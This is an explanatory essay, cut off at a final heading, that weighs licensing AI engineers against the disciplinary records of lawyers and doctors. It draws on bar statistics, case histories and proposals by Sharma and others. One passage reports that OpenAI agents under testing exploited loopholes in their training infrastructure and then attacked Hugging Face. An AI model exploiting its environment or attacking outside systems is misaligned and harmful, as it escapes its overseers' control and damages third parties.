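# Professional self-regulation for AI developers, tested against the disciplinary records of lawyers and doctors

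## How a profession licenses and disciplines its members

Professional self-regulation is a system in which the members of an occupation set its entry rules and conduct standards and judge breaches of them, usually with power given by the state. American lawyers and doctors work under such systems, but the people who build artificial intelligence do not. A company may hire anyone it likes to train or test a model, and no board can bar that person from the work. Some scholars and professional bodies want to change this for engineers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether the change would be worth making depends a good deal on whether AI engineers would police their peers effectively if states licensed them and gave them that job. Nobody has tried this, but lawyers and doctors have policed their peers for generations, and their boards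 have kept records.

A licence here means the legal permission a person needs to do certain work. A code of conduct is the set of written duties that a licence holder can be disciplined for breaching. A disciplinary board investigates or judges alleged breaches, and a sanction is the penalty it imposes or asks a court to impose.

The parts of a professional licensing and disciplinary system can develop at different times. *The Massachusetts Bar Discipline System Turns 50* (Kluft, 2024) traces the first case of lawyer discipline in New England to 1639, when a court barred Thomas Lechford from appearing for clients because he had tried to plead a case to the jury outside court. Massachusetts adopted its first written ethics rules in 1972. Before that, a statute let courts remove a lawyer for "deceit, malpractice or other gross misconduct", and judges decided what that covered.

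### What self-regulation is often confused with

Voluntary certification resembles licensing. ISC2, an association of computer-security specialists, awards the CISSP credential to people who pass its exam and have enough work experience, and it can revoke the credential if a holder breaks its code of ethics. But no law reserves security work for CISSP holders, so someone who loses the credential can keep the same job if their employer allows it.

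A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, run or funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for its member firms, often under a government supervisor. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does this for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, although it also qualifies and disciplines individual brokers. The body that leading AI companies were planning in late 2026 is an SRO, closer to the brokers' authority than to the bar.

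Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to Congress that the government license companies or models through a new agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The company would hold the licence, and its engineers would not need one. A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the use of the airwaves, argued against the idea in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). In his experience such licences shut out competitors and enriched the firms that held them, and he expected freely downloadable models to evade AI licensing much as pirate radio stations evade broadcast licensing. Licensing individuals raises the same concern about shutting out competitors.

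Civil liability is separate from professional discipline. A client whose lawyer misses a filing deadline can sue for malpractice and, if she wins, collect what the mistake cost her, but the suit does not affect the lawyer's licence. According to the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *Complaints/Discipline* page, the office has no jurisdiction over civil cases, and anyone seeking damages should find a lawyer. Under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Supreme Judicial Court Rule 4:01*, a lawyer who wins a civil case or is acquitted in a criminal one may still face discipline over the same facts.

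A trial judge's punishment also doesn't rule out professional discipline. In *In re David Glenn Baker* (August 2025), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld a three-year suspension for a lawyer who had already paid a $10,000 fine for failing to complete an ethics course that a bankruptcy judge had ordered him to take. The court reasoned that discipline is concerned with the effect on the public and the bar, while the bankruptcy judge's sanctions had a different purpose.

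### One case in Massachusetts, from first report to last appeal

The Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, heads the Massachusetts system and appoints the twelve members of the Board of Bar Overseers, four of whom are laypeople. A separate Office of Bar Counsel investigates and prosecutes. Lawyers pay for all of it through their annual registration fees, as Kluft explains.

A client with a complaint normally starts with the intake line, the Attorney and Consumer Assistance Program. Staff there try to settle minor problems informally, such as an unreturned phone call or a delay in handing over a file, and pass serious allegations to an assistant bar counsel for formal investigation. *Practice Tips for Navigating the Disciplinary Investigation Process* (LaVigne, 2021) lists the other sources of reports: opposing parties, other lawyers, courts, disciplinary offices elsewhere, and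 banks, which report bounced cheques drawn on the trust accounts where lawyers must keep their clients' money. Bar counsel can also open a file without a complaint, for example in response to a newspaper story or an internet posting, but someone must still have noticed a problem first. The system is therefore very nearly complaint-based, meaning that enforcement begins only when someone reports a suspected breach.

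In 2019 bar counsel received notice that electronic withdrawals from the trust account of Judith Knight, a lawyer since 1988, had bounced. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *In re Judith C. Knight*, bar counsel wrote to her on November 4 and asked for records within twenty days. She ignored the letter and, after two reminders, still had not sent any of the records.

Unlike a criminal suspect, a lawyer under investigation may not stay silent. The Massachusetts Bar Association's *Understanding Our Disciplinary System* calls this duty to cooperate with the "prosecutor" a glaring difference from ordinary court proceedings. In January 2020 bar counsel petitioned to suspend Knight for non-cooperation alone. She was suspended, and got her licence back in late February after handing over the documents.

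Investigators then found that Knight had gone more than three years without proper ledgers and had moved three clients' retainers (advance payments for future work) to herself before earning them. Two days after first meeting one of these clients, who was going through a divorce, she paid herself nearly all of his retainer. When he dismissed her and asked for an invoice and a refund, she put him off.

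On June 30, 2021, bar counsel filed a petition for discipline with four counts. A member of the Board, or its chair on appeal, has to approve contested charges before bar counsel can bring them. Until then the matter had been confidential under the rules, which open proceedings to the public once such a petition is served on the lawyer.

A hearing committee, normally two lawyers and one layperson, then judges the case. Anyone can watch the hearing by livestream, according to *After the Complaint* (2026), an article in the Harvard Law School magazine The Practice. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *In re Edward J. Collins* gives the standard of proof as a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not, a lower standard than in criminal cases.

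Knight's hearing took four days in November 2022, with four witnesses and ninety-six exhibits. Bar counsel wanted a three-year suspension, while Knight, by then representing herself, wanted a private admonition. In August 2023 the committee reported that bar counsel had proved the charged violations, and it recommended a two-year suspension. It wrote that in handling retainers, Knight "knew precisely what she was doing, knew it was wrong, and proceeded nonetheless".

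A month later the Board voted unanimously to adopt the report. The Board cannot suspend anyone, so it filed the case with the court, where a single justice held a hearing and ordered the suspension. Colorado Lawyer's *People v. Knight* (2025) dates the judgment to June 3, 2024. Knight appealed to the full court and lost. Colorado, where she was also registered, imposed the same suspension in July 2025. The judgment came four years and seven months after bar counsel's first letter, though Knight caused some of the delay.

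### The range of sanctions

If a disciplinary case is not dismissed, Rule 4:01 determines who may impose each of the possible penalties. For neglect and incompetence, the Board still uses guidelines from a 1997 case, summarised by Kluft, that tie the penalty to the harm.

| Outcome | Who decides | Public? | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Bar counsel, with a Board member's approval | No, and it does not count as discipline | Minor lapses that training or counselling can fix |
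| Admonition | Bar counsel, with a Board member's approval | No, though the complainant learns of it | Neglect that harmed no client |
| Public reprimand | The Board | Yes | Neglect that harmed a client |
| Suspension | The court | Yes | Harm together with a pattern of neglect or another aggravating factor |
| Disbarment | The court | Yes | The gravest cases, such as deliberate misuse of clients' money |

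Admonitions are a mild form of discipline, and the Massachusetts Board of Bar Overseers publishes anonymised summaries of them. One admonition went to a lawyer with no earlier record who had, among other lapses, failed to answer a client's questions about her case. Diversion is milder still, but it does not always prevent later misconduct. Knight had attended a class on trust accounts under a diversion agreement only a few years before she misused her clients' retainers.

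The courts are much harder on lawyers who take money that belongs to a client. Sherin and Lodgen's *Thomas F. Maffei quoted in Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly on SJC disbarment* (2025) describes a lawyer who received $8,000 in insurance money while representing a child hit by a car, and spent it on himself. The court disbarred him even though he later put the money back. Knight avoided the presumption of disbarment or indefinite suspension because a retainer is money the lawyer expects to earn, and the court treats taking it early as less serious than taking money that will never be the lawyer's.

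A disbarred lawyer can apply for reinstatement after about eight years, and must then prove good character and current knowledge of the law. In the meantime, Rule 4:01 bars the lawyer from legal work and, until late in that period, from paralegal work. It also forbids law firms from knowingly employing the lawyer in any capacity. A similar ban in AI would bind companies as much as engineers, since nearly everyone who works on a frontier model is employed by a company.

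### How medical boards differ

Doctors answer to a state medical board, which is part of the state government rather than the courts. The same board usually grants and revokes licences, whereas Massachusetts has one board to examine would-be lawyers and another to discipline them. In most states the governor appoints the members, most of whom are doctors, with a minority from the public; the Massachusetts Board of Registration in Medicine has seats for five doctors and two public members. Anyone may report a doctor, including a patient, a relative or a colleague. Hospitals must report when they restrict a doctor's right to treat patients there for more than thirty days over competence or conduct, and insurers must report malpractice payments. In principle, then, a medical board receives reports from institutions with their own staff and records. Its sanctions resemble those for lawyers, but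 medical boards make more use of partial limits, such as letting a doctor keep the licence but not prescribe certain drugs. Doctors can appeal to the courts.

### The bargain between state and profession

It may seem odd for a state to leave so much of the judging to colleagues of the accused. The usual justification starts from the fact that outsiders cannot assess expert work. A client who loses may have had a good lawyer and a hopeless case, and a patient may recover in spite of the surgeon. Customers therefore cannot be relied on to desert bad practitioners, and an official without the training is not much better placed to spot them. Other practitioners can. So the state reserves the work for licence holders, which protects their incomes, and in return the profession sets standards for entry, pays for enforcement and removes the people who fall short. The law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth,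 in a passage that The Practice's *Introducing the May/June 2026 Issue* (2026) quotes, describes discipline as meant "to take out the lemons and leave the peaches". (She doubts that it does, and thinks it often moves the lemons to poorer customers.)

The monopoly rewards the profession and also gives its sanctions force, because disbarment would mean little if anyone could practise law without a licence. If AI engineers had a code of conduct but no reserved field of work, their board would have about as much power over them as ISC2 has over a security specialist.

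Expertise is a reason for peers to judge a case, but not a reason to expect that they will hear of it. Lawyers have an advantage here because so much of their work passes in front of judges. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court suspended Edward Collins for eighteen months over his handling of one client's eviction. Before bar counsel filed charges in February 2022, a bankruptcy judge had written, in 2018, that Collins was not, or was no longer, "a competent lawyer", and a federal appeals court had fined him for a frivolous appeal. Courts had already done much of the expert assessment in their ordinary work, whereas no judge routinely reads the paperwork of an engineer who skips a safety test.

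Professions have also abused their powers over both licensing and discipline. Control over entry can protect the public from quacks while also protecting members from competition. In 1906, a council of the American Medical Association fully approved only half of the country's 160 medical schools, and state boards adopted its stricter requirements. Over the following decades, more than half of the schools closed or merged, including five of the seven historically Black schools.

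Bar associations dominated lawyer discipline in much of the country until the 1970s, working largely in secret and without professional staff. An American Bar Association commission called the situation "scandalous" in 1970, and a Massachusetts chief justice later wrote that the old system had been open to the charge of "discriminatory or at least indifferent enforcement". Massachusetts responded in 1974 by giving the work to a court-appointed board and full-time staff.

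How much control lawyers still have over their own discipline varies by jurisdiction. In Washington, D.C., the bar association plays no role in discipline, according to the D.C. Board on Professional Responsibility's *BPR Press Guide* (2025). In Mississippi, the disciplinary counsel works inside the bar association, an arrangement found in more than twenty states, according to The Practice. In Massachusetts, which falls between the two, bar associations may nominate members of the Board of Bar Overseers, but the Supreme Judicial Court can ignore the nominations. Lawyers fill eight of the board's twelve seats. The chair who took office in July 2025 is a past president of the state bar association, according to the court's *Supreme Judicial Court Announces New Board of Bar Overseers Officers and Members* (2025).

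## The case for making AI engineering a licensed profession

The most detailed proposal for licensing AI engineers comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Sharma argues that harmful AI comes from irresponsible engineering, and that engineers are better placed to prevent it than regulators or courts. Her first example is the hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing and treating Covid-19 that developers built within months in 2020, some in as little as four weeks. Hospitals used some of them on patients. Researchers later examined 62 of these models and found none fit for clinical use, largely because of elementary mistakes in choosing data and testing the models. Sharma argues that if engineers needed a licence, such mistakes would be malpractice, and engineers who could lose their livelihoods over them would hesitate to sell the tools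 to hospitals.

### How Sharma's system would work

Under Sharma's plan, the federal government would create a licensing board, and anyone building commercial AI products would have to be licensed. Practising engineers and members of the public would sit on the board. Sharma exempts people who do research or contribute to open-source projects, reasoning that a doctor who studies new treatments in a laboratory isn't practising medicine.

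She would leave the board to define AI engineering. Training a model would count and configuring one probably would, but she doesn't settle whether assembling the training data or testing the model would. These gaps matter for safety. In July 2026, during OpenAI's own testing, a large group of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents had first exploited loopholes in their training infrastructure, according to *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026). If the board classed such work as research, or put testing outside the profession, it would have no power over the people closest to the failure.

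The board and the professional associations would write compulsory standards that are much more specific than today's ethics codes. Sharma's model is the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing the literature, testing draft criteria in the field and inviting public criticism. She calls the existing AI guidance from the government's standards institute and computing's professional bodies "threadbare" by comparison.

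Enforcement would begin with a complaint from a colleague or a member of the public, much as it does for lawyers. *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), a shorter essay in which Sharma first made the proposal, gives the example of an engineer who fails to check training data for privacy violations or bias. The board would investigate and could hold a formal hearing, and the engineer could appeal. The penalties would follow those for doctors: censure, fines, compulsory training, probation, limits on the kind of work allowed, suspension and, at worst, loss of the licence. Injured people could also sue the engineer for malpractice, and the court would apply the profession's standard of care, the level of skill and caution that its members customarily show.

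Many people work on an AI model, so Sharma looks to civil engineering for a way to assign responsibility. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that the colleague in charge of that part would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee concluded that the engineer who puts their seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. An AI board could likewise hold whoever gave final approval responsible for everything from the choice of data to red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

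Sharma expects engineers to benefit too, because a binding standard would let them refuse orders that violate it. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if the care would then be negligent. By the same logic, if the profession prohibited the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers release one.

By October 2026 she was putting this benefit first. Asked in Gosier's *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (2026) what professional status would change, she began with the chance to dissent from an order from above "without having to resign", before mentioning investigations and discipline. She also said that a law requiring licences would be no "quick fix", and that engineers from different companies would need ways to meet, share information and learn from one another, which in her view is how professions develop. The article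 had already acknowledged that the process could take years, so her emphasis had changed more than her position.

### Her answers to objections

One objection is that AI has no settled standards for a board to enforce. The legal scholar Bryan Choi favours treating ordinary software developers as professionals in malpractice suits, but he doubts that this approach fits AI engineers, whose field is young and lacks consensus. Sharma replies that a young field is the kind that needs organising. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, yet medicine still has standards. Some errors in AI are already clear, such as using data from Mumbai to predict the weather in La Paz. In her 2023 essay, she expects the first rules to be crude and aimed at the worst practices, with finer rules to follow.

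That answer is good for gross errors but weaker for frontier models, where specialists disagree about how much testing is enough. Sharma herself says that an engineer who holds a minority opinion commits no malpractice if responsible authority supports it. She intends this rule to protect experiment, and it does, but in an unsettled field it would also protect many decisions that later turned out to be dangerous.

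Another objection is that executives decide what a company builds, so licensing engineers targets the wrong people. Sharma answers that executives lack the technical knowledge to judge what is feasible or advisable. A hospital's board sets the budget, but clinical practice limits what the board can order, and she thinks engineering standards would limit AI companies in the same way.

Sharma takes most seriously the objection that professions use licensing to protect themselves. They may lower the standards they have to meet, enforce them too rarely or keep competitors out. She admits that some licences, such as those for hair braiding, are hard to justify, and that state medical boards punish too little, which she blames on a lack of money and staff. She proposes a well-funded federal board, open proceedings and enough lay members to balance the practising engineers.

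She also suggests that a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for accounting. This would change the proposal more than she acknowledges. Engineers would still write the rules, but government officials would punish breaches, and much of the case for self-regulation depends on the claim that only peers have the expertise to judge.

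### Earlier and narrower versions

The idea predates Sharma's article. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) proposed a unified AI profession with a compulsory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk systems. They imagine developers who discover that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities, and whose managers ignore the complaint or threaten to replace them. Society would be better off if every developer refused such work, but anyone who refuses alone may lose their job. With a universal licence, they argue, the employer would gain little by firing the objector, because any replacement would have to follow the same code.

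This is a more exact reason than Sharma's to think that a licence would protect dissent. The licence would need wide coverage, though, because the protection weakens if the company can move the work to a country without the licence or find a second developer who interprets the professional code differently. Strümke and her co-authors accept that professional codes might have less effect than they hope.

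BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, has asked for something milder. Its deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference in Edinburgh in September 2026 that AI was reaching the point where society expects more than technical ability from practitioners. O'Sullivan reports that she cited the training of doctors and the codes and oversight of lawyers and architects, and called for standards, independent scrutiny and regulation "where it is needed". The emerging profession she described is largely AI assurance, which means checking whether a system is safe and does what its supplier claims. BCS leads a government-backed consortium on AI assurance.

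Four out of five BCS members surveyed wanted recognised ethics training or certification, though a recognised certificate would also raise their own standing. Without a licensing law, the certificate would have no more force than ISC2's security credential.

Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked in technology start-ups and government, would license far fewer people than Sharma but give the licence legal force. His *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to obey. Each developer would name "safety officers", who would form a cross-company committee with direct access to the organisation's board. The organisation could require the people who sign off mandatory safety evaluations to hold a licence, which would make them personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another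 employer.

This version avoids some of the problems with Sharma's. Nobody has to define AI engineering, because the licence is tied to signing, and a disciplinary board can see from the signature whom to question. The proposal's weakness is that an officer can vouch only for what colleagues show her. If someone runs an evaluation badly or leaves an awkward result out of the file, she may sign in good faith, and the person who misled her might not hold a licence. As a further check, Thomas would have the organisation's own staff audit developers' practices, from data selection to monitoring after release.

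### Five premises of the disciplinary argument

For licensing to make AI safer through discipline, five things have to be true.

1. **A standard exists to judge conduct by.** Without one, a board can't tell a careless decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly.
2. **Breaches come to light.** Sharma relies on colleagues and the public to notice and report them.
3. **A breach can be laid to a person.** Sharma would choose the engineer who gave final approval, and Thomas the officer who signed.
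4. **Peers will punish it.** Board members who are engineers must be willing to suspend people from their own small field, including some who work for their own employers or friends.
5. **Punishment deters or removes offenders.** Other engineers must take more care because of it, or the offender must really stop doing the work.

The rates implied by the first four premises multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that standards covered half of all dangerous conduct, half of those breaches came to light, the board could trace half of the exposed breaches to someone, and it punished half of the people it identified. One dangerous act in sixteen would then end in a sanction.

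A low rate of penalties would not defeat the argument, since even a rare penalty can deter if it is severe enough. Sharma thinks the threat of malpractice is severe enough to make engineers "steer well clear" of a breach. Lawyers and doctors have long worked under a similar threat, so their disciplinary records are the best available evidence on whether she is right.

### Could an oath work without discipline?

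Sharma also believes that many AI engineers already want to do good, and that a profession would turn that wish into a shared culture. This argument could hold even if a board caught almost nobody. In Gosier's interview, she described the oath as an "ethos" that reinforces itself because it gives people a loyalty to something other than their employer or themselves. Her article cites architects who refused to design prisons they thought unethical and the American Medical Association's ban on assisting in torture.

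Her history of medicine fits this argument less well. By her own account, American doctors began to raise their standards in the nineteenth century after a wave of malpractice suits. The culture may have come later, and with a good deal of outside pressure.

Computing already has something close to a professional oath with no disciplinary system behind it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the field's largest professional bodies, adopted a code of ethics for its members in 1972 and revised it in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment that tested whether the code changes what developers say they would do.

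The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of 34 students and 56 professionals that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that the backbone was the ACM code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read eleven dilemmas, most based on real cases or on questions developers had posted online, and in each chose between two courses of action or answered "unsure".

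The code made no statistically significant difference to responses on any of the eleven dilemmas, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would build such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. The result did not change when the researchers excluded students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

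None of the nineteen students who mentioned recognising the Volkswagen story would build the software, while some of the others would. The researchers suggest that known scandals may influence developers more than principles do. That is plausible, but they didn't randomly assign students to know the story, and those who follow such news may differ in other ways.

The experiment measured intentions rather than conduct, and its groups were small enough that it could have missed a modest effect. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested whether the code adds anything to a general appeal to behave well. Earlier evidence from other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions that found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, and two that found no effect. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the three researchers,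 still told his university's news service (NC State, 2018) that keeping the code up to date was "an admirable thing for ACM to do".

Supporters of an oath can fairly reply that the experiment tested a weak intervention. According to Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, the revised code offers aspirational guidance for deliberation, not a rigid set of rules. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) cites studies finding that such codes often lack guidance developers can act on. Reading a page of principles before a questionnaire is also very different from years of medical training among colleagues who all took the same oath. Sharma wants detailed standards, ethics courses and a professional community, none of which McNamara's experiment gave its participants.

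But even according to the reply, the words of an oath do little on their own. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute cites stronger evidence in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). The meta-analysis he cites, which pools the results of many studies, found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations had made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. If that is right, culture is a poor substitute for discipline, because culture depends partly on people seeing that breaches have consequences.

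### How far AI development resembles medicine

Mittelstadt's main purpose was to challenge the comparison with medicine. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these had settled on principles close to those of medical ethics. He argued that principles had worked in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Three of them bear on licensing: a common aim, a professional history and real accountability. (He also thought that AI lacked proven methods for turning principles into practice.)

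The accountability gap is the easiest for supporters of licensing to address. Mittelstadt observed that the ACM can do no more than expel a member, and a licence is meant to close that gap. He also noted that earlier proposals to license computing professionals had seen little uptake, which is a reason to doubt that legislators will act, but not that a licence would work.

Professional history is harder to create by law. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and medicine rewrote its rules repeatedly after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses in American research. AI developers come from many disciplines and had been through nothing comparable when Mittelstadt wrote. Sharma replies that medicine also started badly. In the mid-1800s perhaps half of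 Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons picked up dropped instruments and kept using them without sterilising them. Strümke and colleagues add that critics treat present conditions as fixed when the purpose of reform is to change them, and they would rather not wait for a disaster before starting reform.

Both replies show that a profession can grow from poor beginnings, but they don't remove a difficulty Mittelstadt finds in the work itself. A doctor often sees the effect of a decision quickly, while AI developers may never learn what their choices did, and there may be no one who fully understands the system. Medicine built its standards by learning from visible failures, so if AI developers seldom see theirs, their standards will improve more slowly, however good their institutions are.

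The most serious difference may be that developers lack a common aim. Doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. Developers have no equivalent, and Mittelstadt points out that companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Sharma would respond with the example of accountants, who work for the company that pays them. American courts still came to let outsiders who relied on accountants' work sue over careless audits, and a statute could create a similar duty to the public for AI engineers. The example shows that a profession can owe duties to people who aren't its clients, but it is weaker evidence that those duties prevent harm, since Sharma also writes that lax accounting contributed to more than one financial crisis.

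One can accept Mittelstadt's comparison and still support licensing. In *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) repeat the comparison, cite the ACM experiment and conclude that the law should regulate developers, because where software development is unregulated there is nobody to hold to a professional standard. Mittelstadt also suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with tools such as facial recognition for the police. He found it odd that society licenses people who provide a public service but not those who build systems to replace their judgement.

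In the same list of recommendations, however, he called for a shift from professional ethics to organisational ethics. He warned that focusing on unethical individuals conveniently draws attention away from companies whose business model is the problem, and that even a conscientious developer can do only what the employer allows.

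## How often lawyers are disciplined, for what, and who they are

The Practice reports that American states' spending on lawyer discipline ranged from more than $400 per lawyer in California and Hawaii to less than $100 in Ohio and South Dakota in the 2023 edition of the American Bar Association's survey of disciplinary systems, which not every state answers. Public discipline, meaning any published sanction from a reprimand to disbarment, is rare in both well-funded and poorly funded systems. In 2018, disciplinary agencies in 45 states and the District of Columbia received 83,073 complaints and publicly disciplined 2,872 lawyers, about 0.23% of those with active licences, according to *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide*, a summary of the association's figures by the insurer Lawyers Mutual.

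Nearly half of the 2,872 lawyers were suspended, and another 631 were disbarred. The annual rate of public discipline stayed between 0.22% and 0.38% from 1998 to 2018, although the states reporting changed from year to year. The disbarment rate fell from 0.07% or 0.08% of lawyers a year at the start of that period to 0.05% or 0.06% at the end.

State discipline rates vary widely around the national average. Nevada publicly disciplined 0.78% of its lawyers in 2018 and Iowa 0.73%, while Illinois and New York each disciplined 0.11%. Lawyers' conduct alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference, so a state's rate also depends on its regulators. David Atkins, who defended lawyers in disciplinary cases for 35 years, told The Practice that each state has "a different culture and a different attitude" towards the work.

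Most complaints end in dismissal. LawNext's *More than 6200 lawyers sanctioned* (2005) summarises the association's survey for 2003, when agencies received 119,863 complaints and had another 32,422 pending. They dismissed more than 62,000 at the outset, because the agency had no jurisdiction or the facts alleged would not have been misconduct, and a further 45,000 after investigation. They publicly sanctioned 3,725 lawyers and privately sanctioned 2,495. In 2018 agencies publicly disciplined about 3.5 lawyers for every 100 complaints, a ratio similar to that in 2003.

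Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who doubts that discipline removes bad lawyers, estimates that roughly 3% of complaints lead to any disciplinary action. In Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Do Problematic Lawyers End Up Serving the Neediest Clients?*, she treats this as one sign of a lax system. It might be, but people also complain about lawyers who lost a hopeless case or represented the other side, and a good board would dismiss many of those complaints. The Massachusetts intake line handled 3,773 complaints in 2025 and referred about 5% for formal investigation. An independent reviewer would have to reread a sample of the other 95% to determine whether that was too few.

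Complaints have risen recently in some states. Pirtle's *Department Report* counts 522 grievances against Idaho lawyers in 2025, up from 378 the year before, and calls the increase part of a national trend. California's disciplinary prosecutors opened more than 21,000 cases in the year to June 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the State Bar of California's *2025 Annual Discipline Report* (2025). Advocacy groups are a new source of complaints, which they file based on public information. Bloomberg Law's *Attorney Discipline Moves Into Public Eye* (2025) notes that about 30 jurisdictions allow this, but most complaints still come from people with personal knowledge of what the lawyer did.

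### From complaint to sanction in Washington and Virginia

Washington State had 41,375 licensed lawyers in 2025, 34,203 of them active. Its Office of Disciplinary Counsel opened 2,228 grievances that year, according to Washington State Bar News' *2025 Snapshot > WSBA Discipline System Annual Report*. Most grievances came from clients, former clients and the clients of opposing lawyers.

Grievances go through much the same stages as in Massachusetts. In 2025 the office sent four cases to diversion and filed 27 public formal complaints, and hearing officers held nine hearings.

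The state sanctioned 45 lawyers that year, one of them twice. The sanctions were four admonitions, eleven reprimands, eighteen suspensions, seven disbarments and six resignations in place of discipline. Most of these cases evidently ended without a hearing, which can happen when a lawyer agrees to a sanction or resigns, or when the state's supreme court copies another state's penalty. Thirteen lawyers left the profession through disbarment or resignation, about one in every 2,600 active lawyers.

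*Statistics on Virginia's Discipline of Lawyers* (2022), compiled by the law firm Sands Anderson, reports that the Virginia State Bar received 3,113 complaints in the 2022 fiscal year and assigned 473 new ones to its bar counsel. Public discipline consisted of 34 admonitions or reprimands, 18 suspensions and 19 revocations, which are Virginia's form of disbarment. Thirteen of the revocations were by consent. The state also issued 38 private sanctions.

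| | United States, 2018 | Virginia, fiscal 2022 | Washington, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active lawyers | About 1.25 million | 31,655 | 34,203 |
| Complaints | 83,073 | 3,113 | 2,228 |
| Public discipline | 2,872 lawyers | 71 sanctions | 45 lawyers |
| Complaints per 100 lawyers | 6.6 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Public discipline per 100 complaints | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Public discipline per 1,000 lawyers | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

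These ratios compare complaints and sanctions from the same year, although many of the sanctions came from earlier complaints. Several complaints may also concern the same lawyer. Still, the ratios show that discipline can be rare for different reasons. Virginia turns complaints into sanctions only slightly more often than Washington does, and its higher discipline rate comes mainly from receiving more complaints per lawyer. Washington receives about as many complaints per lawyer as the country as a whole but disciplines a far smaller share of its lawyers, even though it counts admonitions as public discipline and Massachusetts, for one, does not.

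A lawyer is disciplined only if someone notices a breach and reports it, and a board then upholds the report and imposes a penalty. Official statistics begin with the report, so the figures above leave out breaches that nobody noticed or reported.

### What clients complain about

Neglect is at or near the top of most lists of complaints and disciplinary offences. In Illinois in 2024, it was the subject of 25% of complaints, ahead of incompetence, poor communication, billing disputes and mishandled trust funds, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Highlights from the Illinois Attorney Registration Disciplinary Commission's 2024 Annual Report* (2025). In Ohio in 2025, neglect was the most common disciplinary offence, at 20%, followed by judicial misconduct at 8%, excessive fees at 6% and false statements at 5%, according to the Ohio Board of Professional Conduct. The Practice reports that 23%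 of the 516 complaints Mississippi received in 2024–25 concerned communication and 12% concerned neglect.

The cases that end in sanctions involve a similar mix of problems, but a larger share concern money. The Daily Record (2022) reported that 24 of Maryland's cases against sanctioned lawyers that year involved failures of competence, diligence or communication, or ignoring a client's decisions. Eleven involved incomplete records, ten the misappropriation of clients' funds and eight some form of dishonesty. Among the complaints Maryland chose to investigate further, the most common allegation was failure to keep a client's property safe.

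A client can readily see three of the seven main subjects on these lists: neglect, silence and an excessive bill. A client notices missing money when a settlement or refund doesn't arrive, but not while the lawyer is borrowing from the account. Incompetence, poor records and false statements are mostly hidden from the client, and a lie told to a court may help the client's case. When these problems are discovered, it is often by a judge, an opponent or a bank, or during an investigation into something else. Judith Knight's missing ledgers, for instance, came to light only after a bank reported bounced withdrawals.

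A disciplinary system that waits for complaints would record more neglect of clients than lying to courts even if neglect were no more common, though it may be. Neglected clients can tell that something is wrong, for example when their lawyer doesn't return their calls. A person put at risk by an AI engineer's skipped test has no similar sign to complain about.

Sanctioned lawyers also tend to be experienced. Most of the lawyers Illinois sanctioned in 2024 were over 60 and had practised for at least 30 years. In Mississippi, the median age of lawyers in misconduct complaints last year was around 50. Melissa Scott, the general counsel of the Mississippi Bar, had heard when she started the job that young lawyers were the problem, but she found that the data had never shown it.

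A third of the disciplined lawyers in Illinois had problems with addiction or mental health, by their own account or according to the commission's staff. This is a problem for the theory of deterrence that Sharma relies on. A lawyer who misses deadlines because he is drinking or depressed probably isn't weighing the chance of losing his licence against the benefit of the breach. Discipline can still protect the public by stopping him from practising, and early treatment might protect the public sooner.

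### What happened to 672,000 lawyers

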